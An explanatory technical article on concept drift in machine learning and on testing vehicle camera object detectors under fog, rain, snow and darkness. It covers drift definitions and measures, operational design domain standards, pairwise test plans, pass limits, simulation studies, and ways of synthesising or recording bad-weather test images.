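# Concept drift and robustness testing of deployed models, with weather as the example

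## What concept drift is, and when bad weather counts as drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a machine-learning model's data. A model learns from past examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and users then apply it to new inputs. As long as the new data resemble the old, the accuracy developers measured before release is a fair guide to accuracy in use. Once they differ, that measurement becomes unreliable, often without any outward sign, because the model still returns an answer for every input.

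The problem arises for vehicle cameras whenever the weather worsens. Their software usually includes an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as car or cyclist, and a score between 0 and 1. Fog greatly changes the image of a car without changing the car itself. Whether that counts as drift, and of which kind, depends on definitions that researchers have not fully agreed on.

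### The parts of a concept

If X is the input and Y is the correct output, the joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as this distribution at a given time, so concept drift has occurred between times t and u if Pₜ(X,Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X,Y). An older definition treated a concept as a rule that assigns one output to each input. Webb and colleagues do not use it because in many applications identical inputs go with different outputs. For example, a grey smudge ten pixels wide at the far end of a road in a camera image is sometimes a car and sometimes a bush, so the best a rule can do is give the probability of each.

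The joint distribution of inputs and outputs is P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how probable each output is given the input.

Virtual drift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, when a fleet of cars goes from a dry summer into a wet November, images with spray and reflections become common, but the correct label for a car behind spray is still "car".

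Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct output for a given input changes. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) describes a model that predicts the Earth's temperature from place and date alone. As the climate warms, the temperature for a given place and date rises, and the predictions become steadily worse. The paper uses this example to illustrate a "hidden context", a cause that is missing from the model's inputs.

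The class frequencies, P(Y), can also change. Fewer people cycle in snow, so cyclists make up a smaller share of the objects in front of the camera. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. Suppose that cyclists are 10% of road users in June and 2% in January, and that a blurred upright outline is four times as common among cyclists as among other road users. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such an outline is a cyclist is 31% in June and 8% in January. This is real drift, because P(Y|X) has changed for this ambiguous input even though cyclists look the same as before.

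Virtual drift, a change in P(X) alone, can raise a model's error rate even though the correct answers stay the same. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that such a change doesn't move the decision boundary, the line that separates inputs of one class from inputs of another. That is true of the ideal boundary, but a trained model only approximates it, and does so best where its training examples were dense. Bayram and colleagues list sparse coverage of the problem space as a cause of failure in its own right. An object detector that learned from clear images approximates the boundary poorly for foggy ones. This adds few errors overall while fog is rare, but in a foggy month much of the input is foggy, and the error rate rises.

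Pure virtual drift is also a somewhat idealised concept for cameras. When fog is dense enough to turn the whole frame grey, the image gives almost no information about whether a car is present, so the probability of a car given that image depends on how much traffic there is that day.

### A wide and a narrow sense of the term

Authors use "concept drift" in a wide sense, for any change in P(X,Y), and in a narrow sense, for real drift only. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses both. Its abstract applies the term primarily to a changing relation between input and output, while a footnote explains that real drift is only one type of concept drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that some authors call virtual drift "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for real drift. Work on vehicles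 often follows this usage. For example, *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) classes changes in illumination, weather, season and the camera as data drift, and simulates all four for a system that recognises traffic signs.

"Virtual drift" also has no settled meaning. Gama and colleagues collected several meanings from earlier papers, and two of them are nearly opposite. In one, the decision boundary changes, while in the other, the target concept is unaffected.

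Papers differ in their formulas for real drift as well as their names for it, and the formula determines whether fog counts. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define real drift as a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, where most authors use P(Y|X). Fog changes how cars look, so it changes P(X|Y) and is real drift by their formula. By the usual formula it is virtual drift, because an image that showed a car before still shows one. When comparing two papers, it is therefore safer to rely on the equation than the label. For weather, the wide sense of drift is more practical, because the narrow sense would exclude most of what rain and fog do to a camera's images.

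### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Drift also varies in how it develops over time. In sudden drift, one concept abruptly replaces another. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. A weather equivalent is a car that leaves a tunnel and enters a snowstorm. In incremental drift, the concept passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out or dusk falls.

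In gradual drift, as the term is usually used, the old and new concepts alternate, with no intermediate states, and the new one appears more and more often. In early winter in a cold country, for example, it snows on one day among many clear ones, then on two or three days a week, then on most days. The data at each moment come from a mixture (1 − f) × P_old + f × P_new, where f rises from 0 to 1. Webb and colleagues call this "probabilistic" drift and reserve "gradual" for any drift in which the change within a set interval stays below a set amount, which can confuse readers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the usual meaning.

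Drift is recurring when an earlier concept returns. The term describes which concept the change leads to, so recurring drift can also be sudden, gradual or incremental.

Webb and colleagues use the term "blip drift" for a new concept that holds only briefly, and mention a debate over whether it should count as drift. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal that a new concept must last at least two time points. Either way, a single frame with mud splashed across the lens is an outlier and needs no response.

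The order of the data can determine what kind of drift a stream has, or whether it has any. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) shows this with recordings from an optical sensor whose readings of insects shift with air temperature. The researchers removed the temperature from the data and arranged the recordings in several orders. Drift was incremental when the temperature rose from 20°C to 40°C over the whole stream, and recurring when it rose and fell in three cycles. There was no drift when recordings from all temperatures were drawn at random throughout, although the stream still contained hot and cold readings. Developers accidentally remove drift in the same way when they shuffle a year of driving images before dividing them into training and test sets. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) reports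 the concern that such random splits hide drift from the people evaluating the model.

### Measuring a drift, and the case of the seasons

Webb and colleagues proposed four quantities to replace loose talk of large or fast drifts. All of them rest on a distance D between two distributions, which they leave open in the definitions. In their own experiments they chose the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two distributions with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ it is

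H = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

A deliberately crude way to describe a camera's input is by the share of driving time in each kind of weather. If January is 50% clear, 30% rain and 20% snow, and July is 80% clear, 20% rain and no snow, the distance between the two months is 0.35. If the next January is identical to the first, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Definition | January to July | January to next January |
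|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | distance between the concepts at start and end, D(t,u) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Duration | elapsed time, u − t | 6 months | 12 months |
| Path length | sum of the distances over ever smaller steps from t to u | at least 0.35 | at least 0.70 |
| Average rate | path length divided by duration | at least 0.70 per year | at least 0.70 per year |

The last column shows recurring drift, in which the concept changes a lot but ends where it began. The rate can also be defined at a single instant, by letting the interval around it shrink. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) recommends computing the same quantities separately for P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), since each shows a different side of a complicated drift. It compares whole periods because estimating a distribution takes a fair amount of data. In *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021),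 duration is critical for telling a turbine fault from a drift.

All these numbers depend on which stretches of data one compares. The arrival of a rain front is a large drift with windows of an hour, but the drift vanishes with windows of a year because both windows include rain. Hinder and colleagues point out that two samples from one source over the same period can also lead to different conclusions about whether drift occurred if they were taken at different frequencies. For example, a camera that stores one frame every 15 July would miss the winter. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that Webb's measures have this weakness, as part of a broader argument that drift detection is an ill-posed problem.

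Researchers disagree about whether the seasons count as drift. Webb and colleagues use them to illustrate cyclical drift. In their example, a city's weather has four concepts, with incremental drift from each to the next, and the cycle repeats every year, "assuming no climate change is present". Read and Žliobaitė argue that drift must be unforeseeable, and that hotter summers and cooler winters are "not drift, just part of the concept".

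The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the observer knows. Hinder and colleagues prove that a data source has drift exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. By that test, seasonal change is drift, because the distribution of images varies with the date. If the model receives the date as an input or has trained on several full years, Read and Žliobaitė's description fits better: winter is one more region of a concept the model has already learned. If the training images all come from May to September, the first winter will be new to the model, even though everyone could predict it. Predictability does change the remedy, because developers can collect winter images in advance.

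Most weather is recurring in this sense. When fog lifts or snow melts, the concept that returns is close to one that held before. Lu and colleagues observe that research on recurring drift concentrates on finding the best match among past concepts, so that an old solution can be reused. A model or setting that worked last winter is a reasonable starting point for the next.

Drift does not reverse itself when its cause only accumulates. Lenses collect scratches and sensors lose sensitivity; *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) lists degrading sensors among the ordinary causes of changing data. A warming climate alters the seasonal mix of weather, and the old mix will not return soon enough to matter to a vehicle fleet. The yearly cycle makes these slow changes easy to miss. *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*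 (2020) uses 18,159 daily weather records from one American air base, from 1949 to 1999, which contain both seasonal and long-term changes. Its tool first detected shifts between seasons and then helped a forecaster find abnormal long-term changes. Comparing each January with earlier Januaries removes most of the yearly cycle, but some winters are still milder than others, so a trend needs many years of data before it stands out.

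### How fog changes the meaning of a score

A vehicle's braking or planning software rarely works from pixels directly. It receives boxes and scores from a detector, so drift that is virtual for the detector can be real for this software. To illustrate this general mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.6 contain real objects in clear air, but only 50 do in fog. The definition of a car hasn't changed, but a box with that score is now less likely to contain a real object.

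For example, suppose two kinds of box get a score of 0.6. In any weather, boxes around a sharp outline are right 90% of the time and boxes around a blurred shape 40% of the time. In clear air, 80 of the 100 boxes are sharp and 20 are blurred, which gives 72 + 8 = 80 real objects. In fog, 20 are sharp and 80 are blurred, which gives 18 + 32 = 50. In terms of the image this is virtual drift, because the odds for each kind of box stayed the same and only the mix changed. But the braking software receives only the score, so for that software it is real drift: the probability that a box scored 0.6 is a real object has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.

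P(real | score s) is the sum of P(real | x) × P(x | score s) over all images x that receive the score s. Weather changes only the second factor. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the general result that when covariate shift holds for the inputs X, it is guaranteed to hold for a summary of X only if the summary is invertible, meaning that X could be recovered from it. A score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, so it is far from invertible. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) adds that the property may still carry over for some particular changes in the inputs. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether fog changes what a given object detector's scores mean.

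Measurements of how bad weather affects calibration are mixed so far. A model's confidence scores are calibrated when they match the share of correct answers. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of correct answers. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), this error rose from 0.2017 in clear weather to 0.2843 in rain for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The error stayed low in both clear and bad weather for models of the YOLO family, which do both steps at once.

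The meaning of a score can change even when its calibration error stays low or stable. In the invented example, the score is 0.2 too low in clear air and 0.1 too high in fog, so the calibration error at that score halves while the share of real objects drops by 30 percentage points. To catch this, testers have to check the share of correct boxes at each score separately for each kind of weather. Correcting the scores also does not restore the images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work on simulated fog in which recalibration improved the scores, but the boxes were still less accurately placed.

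### The basic measures of an object detector

Testers decide whether a model's box is correct by comparing it with a box that a person drew around the object. They compute the overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule accepts a box if its class is right and the overlap is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. If a street contains 100 cars and the model draws 90 boxes, of which 80 correctly mark different cars and 10 are false detections, precision is 89%, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

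These figures depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the deployed system acts on a detection. Lowering it usually lets the system find more cars but also produces more false detections. To summarise this trade-off, testers plot precision against recall over all thresholds, take the area under the curve for each class, and average over the classes. The result is called mAP50 when the overlap rule is set at 0.5. Some studies use a different overlap rule, so their figures are not interchangeable with mAP50. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that look for drones, accepts an overlap of 0.25.

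mAP50 depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. If fog lowered every score by a third and kept the order, mAP50 would not move at all, and a system with a fixed threshold would start to miss cars. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) accordingly reports calibration next to average precision, in tests that include three levels of simulated fog.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

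Before release, robustness testing measures how much of its performance a fixed model keeps under conditions the testers choose. The testers know which condition each image belongs to and can hold other things constant. *Beyond Clear Skies* uses recordings of the same urban scenes in summer and winter, with the camera position and field of view unchanged, so differences in the results come from the season's appearance rather than the scene. Time plays no part in such a test, which would give the same result if someone had recorded the winter images first.

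Drift monitoring happens after a model is released, when nobody knows which conditions it will face. Hinder and colleagues describe the task as giving a human operator or an automatic process the information needed to keep the system running properly. That information is whether and when the data changed, how severely, and in which part. The available methods depend on whether the correct answers ever become known. On the road, they often become known only after a delay or not at all.

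Testing and monitoring cover each other's gaps. A test covers only the conditions that someone thought of, so it can miss the effects of a lens that gets scratched three years later. Monitoring can detect changes that nobody anticipated, but only after vehicles have already been driving in them. Since most weather recurs, developers can test for much of it in advance and leave ageing sensors and the shifting climate to monitoring.

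Robustness tests and drift alarms can also give different results. A model that never learned to recognise cars in snow fails a snow test on the day it is released, before any drift has occurred. A rainy month can correctly set off a drift alarm even when the model works as well in rain as in sunshine.

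## Choosing which weather conditions to test

An instruction to test a model in bad weather doesn't specify the type of weather, its severity, what it is combined with, or which result counts as a failure. To settle these questions, developers can first state where the system should work, then list the factors that could disturb it, give each factor a unit and severity levels, choose combinations, and set a pass limit before anyone runs the model.

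### Stating the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work, including weather, light and road type. The current international standard for describing one is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It applies mainly to level 3 and level 4 automation, where the car does all the driving inside its domain, though at level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request.

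ISO 34503 sorts conditions into scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the vehicle itself. Its format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and the standard calls for objective boundaries. A conditional statement might allow 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Testers then need rain cases at 70 mph only to check that the car slows down.

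Britain's PAS 1883 has a similar purpose. The original version, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), was a specification that later informed ISO 34503. The current edition, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025), is guidance on applying the ISO standard. BSI, the British standards body, removed the content that ISO had superseded and added examples. The project page mentions detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

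In ISO 34503, ISO asks developers to analyse the domain early on to create a set of test scenarios, and then to test the system's behaviour in them. Neither this standard nor BSI's 2025 guide explains how to run a weather test, and both exclude basic test procedures and monitoring requirements from their scope.

The remaining standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A camera that cannot see a cyclist through fog may have no fault, so its failure falls under this standard, while component faults fall under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and on activities during operation. It includes criteria for evaluating safety before release and a list of topics to observe afterwards. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO had a working draft of its successor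 in July 2026. Whether any of these documents legally binds a manufacturer depends on the country.

### Giving each factor a unit

The factors most likely to interfere with a camera are fog, rain, snow, dust, glare, darkness, a wet road and a dirty lens. Khastgir's 2020 edition gives measures for most of them. These measures are still a convenient starting point, but anyone writing a formal definition today should check them against ISO 34503.

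| Factor | Measure | Levels in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | optical range, m | none |
| Dust, smoke | visibility, with the kind of particle | none |
| Rain | intensity, mm/h | light below 2.5; moderate to 7.6; heavy to 50; violent to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | visibility to a person, km | light above 1; moderate 0.5 to 1; heavy below 0.5 |
| Darkness | illuminance, lux | day above 2,000; night below 1; low light between |
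| Glare | sun's elevation in degrees, and its direction | no level for glare itself |
| Road surface | category | includes wet, standing water, flooded, icy, snow |
| Dirty lens | none | none |

Optical range is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. The same quantity appears in the formula that researchers use to add fog to clear images. The 2020 edition has no bands for fog, so testers must choose their own. It makes sense to place them around the distances at which the car has to recognise things. If a car needs to see 100 m ahead, testers would learn far more from levels of 400, 200, 100 and 50 m than from four levels above 500 m.

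Glare and dirt also need measures that testers define themselves. For glare, testers could record the angle between the sun and the camera's direction. For dirt, they could record its position and the share of the lens it covers, since a small splash covering the horizon in the image may hide every distant car. The description should be detailed enough for another team to recreate the condition.

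The table also shows why a label such as "rain" is too coarse, since it covers everything from drizzle to more than 100 mm/h. Even "heavy rain", which runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, can be too broad. In one of Khastgir's examples, a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, so images labelled "heavy rain" could fall above or below that limit. If an object detector found 90% of pedestrians in those images, testers couldn't tell whether it worked within the limit.

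A rainfall rate in mm/h can also be misleading without the time interval and spatial scale it applies to. Ten minutes of rain at 60 mm/h followed by fifty dry minutes gives an hourly average of 10 mm/h. The 2020 edition therefore requires both the interval and the spatial scale, although its trial example omits them.

Everyday labels also combine several causes. A photograph labelled "rain" may contain falling drops, reflections from a wet road, water on the lens and dim light from thick cloud. These don't always occur together. A road stays wet after a shower, and a passing lorry can spray the lens under a clear sky. Testers who record the causes separately can find out which ones make the model perform worse.

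### Testing beyond the boundary

It is worth testing a system in conditions where its developers don't claim it works, because vehicles will encounter those conditions anyway. ISO 34503 distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions where the vehicle will operate. The target domain may include conditions that the design domain leaves out. ISO also accepts that, in practice, no definition will cover everything a vehicle encounters, and it calls for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its domain.

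Khastgir notes that rain intensity can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A shuttle with a limit of 10 mm/h may therefore drive into a burst of 15 mm/h while the nearest rain gauge still reads 8 mm/h. Tests at 8, 10, 12 and 15 mm/h would show how quickly performance falls around the limit. Suppose the system misses 5% of pedestrians at 10 mm/h. If the miss rate rises to 6% at 15 mm/h, the system has some room to react late, but if it jumps to 40%, the limit is too close to the point where performance drops sharply, and developers should lower it.

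To pass a test outside the domain, a system must recognise that conditions have become too bad and respond safely, but it doesn't have to find every pedestrian. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 lists several responses: a reduced operating mode, a request for a person to take over, or a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. Testing these responses requires conditions outside the domain.

### Choosing combinations

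Bad weather usually changes several conditions at once, and Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind. The number of combinations makes this difficult. Five factors at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 cases, even without varying the road, traffic or speed.

Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. It requires only that every level of each factor occur at least once with every level of each other factor. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, and each case covers only one of them, so a plan needs at least 16 cases, which is also enough for five factors. In the plan below, level 0 is undisturbed and level 3 is the most severe. The three digits in each cell are the levels of rain, standing water and lens dirt, in that order.

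| | Darkness 0 | Darkness 1 | Darkness 2 | Darkness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 | 3 1 2 |
| Fog 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 3 2 | 3 2 0 | 2 0 3 |
| Fog 2 | 2 2 2 | 3 0 1 | 0 1 3 | 1 3 0 |
| Fog 3 | 3 3 3 | 2 1 0 | 1 0 2 | 0 2 1 |

Five factors form ten pairs, so there are 10 × 16 = 160 pairs of levels to cover. Each case covers ten of them, and 16 cases cover all 160 exactly once.

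The plan is much less likely to catch failures that depend on three factors together, because its 16 cases include only a quarter of the possible triples of levels (160 of 640). Suppose an object detector fails whenever fog, darkness and rain are all at level 2 or worse. It would fail in 128 of the 1,024 combinations but pass every case in the table. The four cells in the bottom right corner, where fog and darkness are both that severe, all have rain at level 0 or 1. A plan of 64 cases can cover every triple, but it could still miss failures that depend on four factors.

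A failure in this plan is also hard to trace to one factor. Every case except the clear one in the top left corner disturbs four factors at once, so testers have to repeat a failed case with one factor removed at a time. Averages are easier to interpret. Each level of fog occurs once with each level of every other factor, so comparing the averages of the four rows gives a fair first estimate of fog's effect, provided that the factors don't interact strongly.

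Some combinations may also be impossible, such as a cloudburst on a dry road. Deleting such a case leaves other pairs uncovered, so testers have to rebuild the plan with that combination excluded. They should also manually add the clear-weather baseline if it is missing, each factor alone at its worst, and any combination typical of the area, such as fog on an unlit wet road in November. A pairwise plan doesn't reflect how often each combination occurs, which matters when testers average the results.

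### Fixing the pass limit

Testers should write down the pass limit before they see any results. Otherwise it is easy, even with good intentions, to settle on a limit that the model happens to meet. The best basis for a limit is the driving task. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, started from the distance a car needs to stop at a stop sign. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, they used

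stopping distance in metres = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the stopping distance is about 26 m. The team set the limit at 25.55 m. By that distance, the stop sign's average score across five object detectors had to reach 0.75, and it had to stay there as the car approached. Otherwise, a system might start braking and then release the brakes if the sign seemed to vanish.

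On wet asphalt with f = 0.25, however, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 m. The team used the dry-road distance for all its cases, including those with heavy rain, which made them easy to compare. A release test needs a limit that changes with the weather. Under the dry-road limit, a car that first recognised the sign at 30 m in the rain would pass the test and still drive past the stop line. "Wet or icy" is also too broad a condition, because the paper gives such roads friction values from 0.1 to 0.6, which correspond to stopping distances from 107 m down to 29 m at 30 mph.

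### Which factors matter most: evidence from simulation

If testers knew which factors did the most harm, they could test those factors at more levels and the rest at fewer. A February 2026 study by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses this question with CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 30 mph, and the team ran five object detectors on its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five had been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs.

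The first set of experiments varied five weather parameters at three levels each. Cloudiness, precipitation and fog density were 0%, 33.33% or 66.67%, and the sun's altitude was −10°, 23.33° or 56.67°. The fifth parameter was the sun's compass direction. The researchers combined these settings with four situations in which other objects hid the sign to different degrees or not at all, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 cases. A second set of 1,056 cases extended the weather parameters to the simulator's full range and added more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

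Fog density and sun altitude were the most influential weather parameters. The team compared the parameters two at a time on heatmaps of the spread in the scores. In the example it presents, YOLOv8's scores varied most with the densest fog and the sun below the horizon. More fog also consistently lowered YOLOv8's average score, however much of the sign was visible. The researchers report similar trends for the other models.

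The rest of the scene can matter a lot too. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average score was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. With cloud, rain, fog and darkness added, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 m, so the ambulance caused most of the delay. But a case with full cloud, maximum rain, 57% fog, a low sun and a tree in front of the sign reached about 0.70 at the stopping distance, just below the 0.75 limit. Testing only the worst weather would therefore have missed the more serious failure, which happened in clear weather.

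A simulator can change the fog and leave everything else identical, so the ranking is useful for screening. It is a good reason to test fog and low light at finer levels in the next round, and to try to reproduce the worst combinations with real cameras.

The same order may not hold on real roads. A factor's apparent influence depends on how widely the team varied it. The sun's altitude ranged from night to broad daylight, while the other settings were percentages on the simulator's scale, with no conversion to metres of visibility or mm/h of rain. If the team had tested fog only up to 20%, it might have ranked below rain. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather effects and that its images are not photorealistic.

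Some parameters mix several causes. In the simulator, precipitation adds puddles, falling rain and droplets on the camera all at once, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of a wet road from that of a wet lens. Sun altitude stands for both darkness and glare. The paper describes −10° as night in one experiment and as a source of intense glare in another, although a real sun 10° below the horizon cannot shine into a lens. Snow and dust were not among the parameters, so their absence from the top of the ranking is not evidence that they matter less.

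The spread in the scores is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it is small when a condition makes all five models miss the sign. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this, and it happened when they drove a real car at 25 mph towards a sign partly hidden by a person. At the stopping distance of 19 m, the average score was about zero and the models' scores barely differed. A ranking of conditions should therefore use missed signs as well as the spread.

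That drive and another at 10 mph were the only checks the study reported outside the simulator. Both used a partly hidden sign, and neither compared different levels of fog or sun. They support the finding that obstructions can delay recognition or make it unstable, but the ranking of the weather factors still needs to be tested with real images.

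## Obtaining test data for bad weather

Testers need images for every condition in their plan, and the rarer combinations may not occur on nearby roads for months. They can get these images in five ways: applying generic filters to clear photographs, calculating how fog or rain would change each photograph, building the whole scene in a simulator, using artificial weather in a chamber or on a test track, and recording real weather on the road.

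| Source | Realism | Control | Cost | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | low; they ignore distance | exact, but without physical units | very low | copied from the clear image |
| Physical rendering | moderate; some effects missing | exact, for fog in metres of visibility | low | copied from the clear image |
| Full simulator | moderate; artificial scenes | complete, including traffic | low once it is running | automatic |
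| Chamber or test track | real water and sensors, few scenes | good, but settings can be off | high | easy, since staff place the objects |
| Road recordings | highest | almost none | high | manual, and hardest in the worst weather |

Physical rendering and simulators with calibrated fog can both show the same street at visibilities of 400, 200, 100 and 50 m with nothing else changed. Only road recordings contain all the effects of bad weather, including those that nobody thought to model.

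### Filters for clear photographs

The standard set of filters comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. It has 15 kinds of distortion, including snow, frost, fog, brightness and various kinds of blur and noise, each at five severity levels. The frost filter lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image. Other researchers applied the same filters to street scenes later that year. Because the filters ignore distance, a car 10 m away gets as much fog as one 100 m away.

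The severity levels are also hard to relate to an operational design domain, since "fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, ties its levels to real photographs instead. It uses two image statistics for rain and two for snow that distinguish bad weather from clear, and requires the statistics of each synthetic level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values in real rain or snow. According to the paper, this checks only the chosen statistics, and models might still rank differently in natural weather.

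### The fog model

Fog changes an image in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. This added light is the airlight, which makes distant things look pale. The standard formula combines the two effects for each pixel:

observed light = scene light × t + airlight × (1 − t).

Here t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. In uniform fog it falls exponentially with distance:

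t = exp(−βd),

where d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog per metre. At the optical range, or visibility, t has fallen to 0.05, so a black object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. Solving exp(−β × visibility) = 0.05 gives β ≈ 3 / visibility.

A visibility of 150 m therefore means a β of about 0.02 per metre. About 37% (exp(−1)) of the scene light arrives from 50 m away, and about 14% (exp(−2)) from 100 m away.

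For example, suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2 and the road behind it 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the airlight is 0.8. In clear air, the car and the road differ by 51 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. At 50 m in this fog, the car has a brightness of 0.58 and the road 0.65, a difference of 19 steps. At 100 m, the difference is only 7 steps. The fog adds the same amount of airlight to both, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to t.

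The best-known early use of the formula is Foggy Cityscapes (2018), which adds uniform fog to street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded in and around Germany. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes a newer version that works on any clear photograph, but must estimate the distance to each pixel and the airlight.

Mohamed and Huang estimate distances with a neural network that needs only the image. They also tried filling the gaps between measurements from lidar, a sensor that finds distances with laser pulses. This was more accurate within 120 m, with a typical error of 1.9 m compared with 3.9 m for the network, but it placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 m away and so left them too clear. The network's larger error is tolerable in moderate fog, because at a β of 0.02, an error of 4 m changes the transmission by about 8%.

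They take the airlight from pixels more than 1,000 m away, which are mostly sky. Since a blue sky would produce blue fog, they replace this colour with a neutral grey and keep its brightness within a range they measured in more than 2,000 real foggy images.

Unlike fog in the uniform model, real fog is patchy and varies with height, and some researchers imitate this by adding random variation to β. At night, headlights and street lamps create bright halos, so a single value for the airlight no longer works. A photograph from a sunny day also keeps its hard shadows, dry road and clean lens under the added fog. It may also show too much traffic, because, as Mohamed and Huang point out, fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets in dense fog.

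### Adding rain to a photograph

Rain is harder to simulate because it changes the ground as well as the air. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) adds the effects of rain in four steps. The program first mirrors the scene in the road surface and blurs the reflection, then adds puddles, then fog, and finally ten layers of rain streaks, which are long and sharp nearby and short and faint in the distance. The program uses existing models to estimate distances and find the road, and testers can set the intensity of the rain.

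Building the image in steps also shows which effect lowers accuracy most. The team tested two segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or car to every pixel. Adding reflections to the streaks caused the largest further drop in accuracy, and puddles lowered it slightly more. Many older programs draw only streaks and fog, without reflections.

The method doesn't yet include drops on the lens, which are common in images taken from inside a car, and it is designed for daylight. A tester who needs images taken through a dirty lens or of a wet road at night has to find them elsewhere.

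### Simulators, chambers and test tracks

A full simulator supplies the road, the traffic and the exact position of every object, so its labels are free of human error. *FogDrive* (2026) is a dataset from CARLA, the simulator that Vassilev and colleagues used for their stop-sign tests. It contains camera and lidar data at three calibrated fog densities. The current release covers three sizes of four-wheeled vehicle, and labels for pedestrians and two-wheelers are still in preparation. The developers deliberately left the radar data undegraded, so the dataset can't be used to test whether fog affects radar. They advise users to confirm any result with real measurements before applying it to real fog.

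Weather chambers and test tracks expose real sensors to real water. Operators can repeat a scene with and without rain, and they know where every dummy pedestrian stands. But the rain may not match the machine's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao et al., 2026) cites measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, while 101 mm/h produced 83 mm/h. A system that passed a test set to 50 mm/h at CARISSMA was therefore tested at less than two-thirds of that intensity.

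The rain also varies within a facility. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and calculated the intensity of real rain that each path through the area represented. Two of the most suitable paths represented 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. A shuttle with a limit of 10 mm/h would be tested outside its operational design domain on the first path and inside it on the second.

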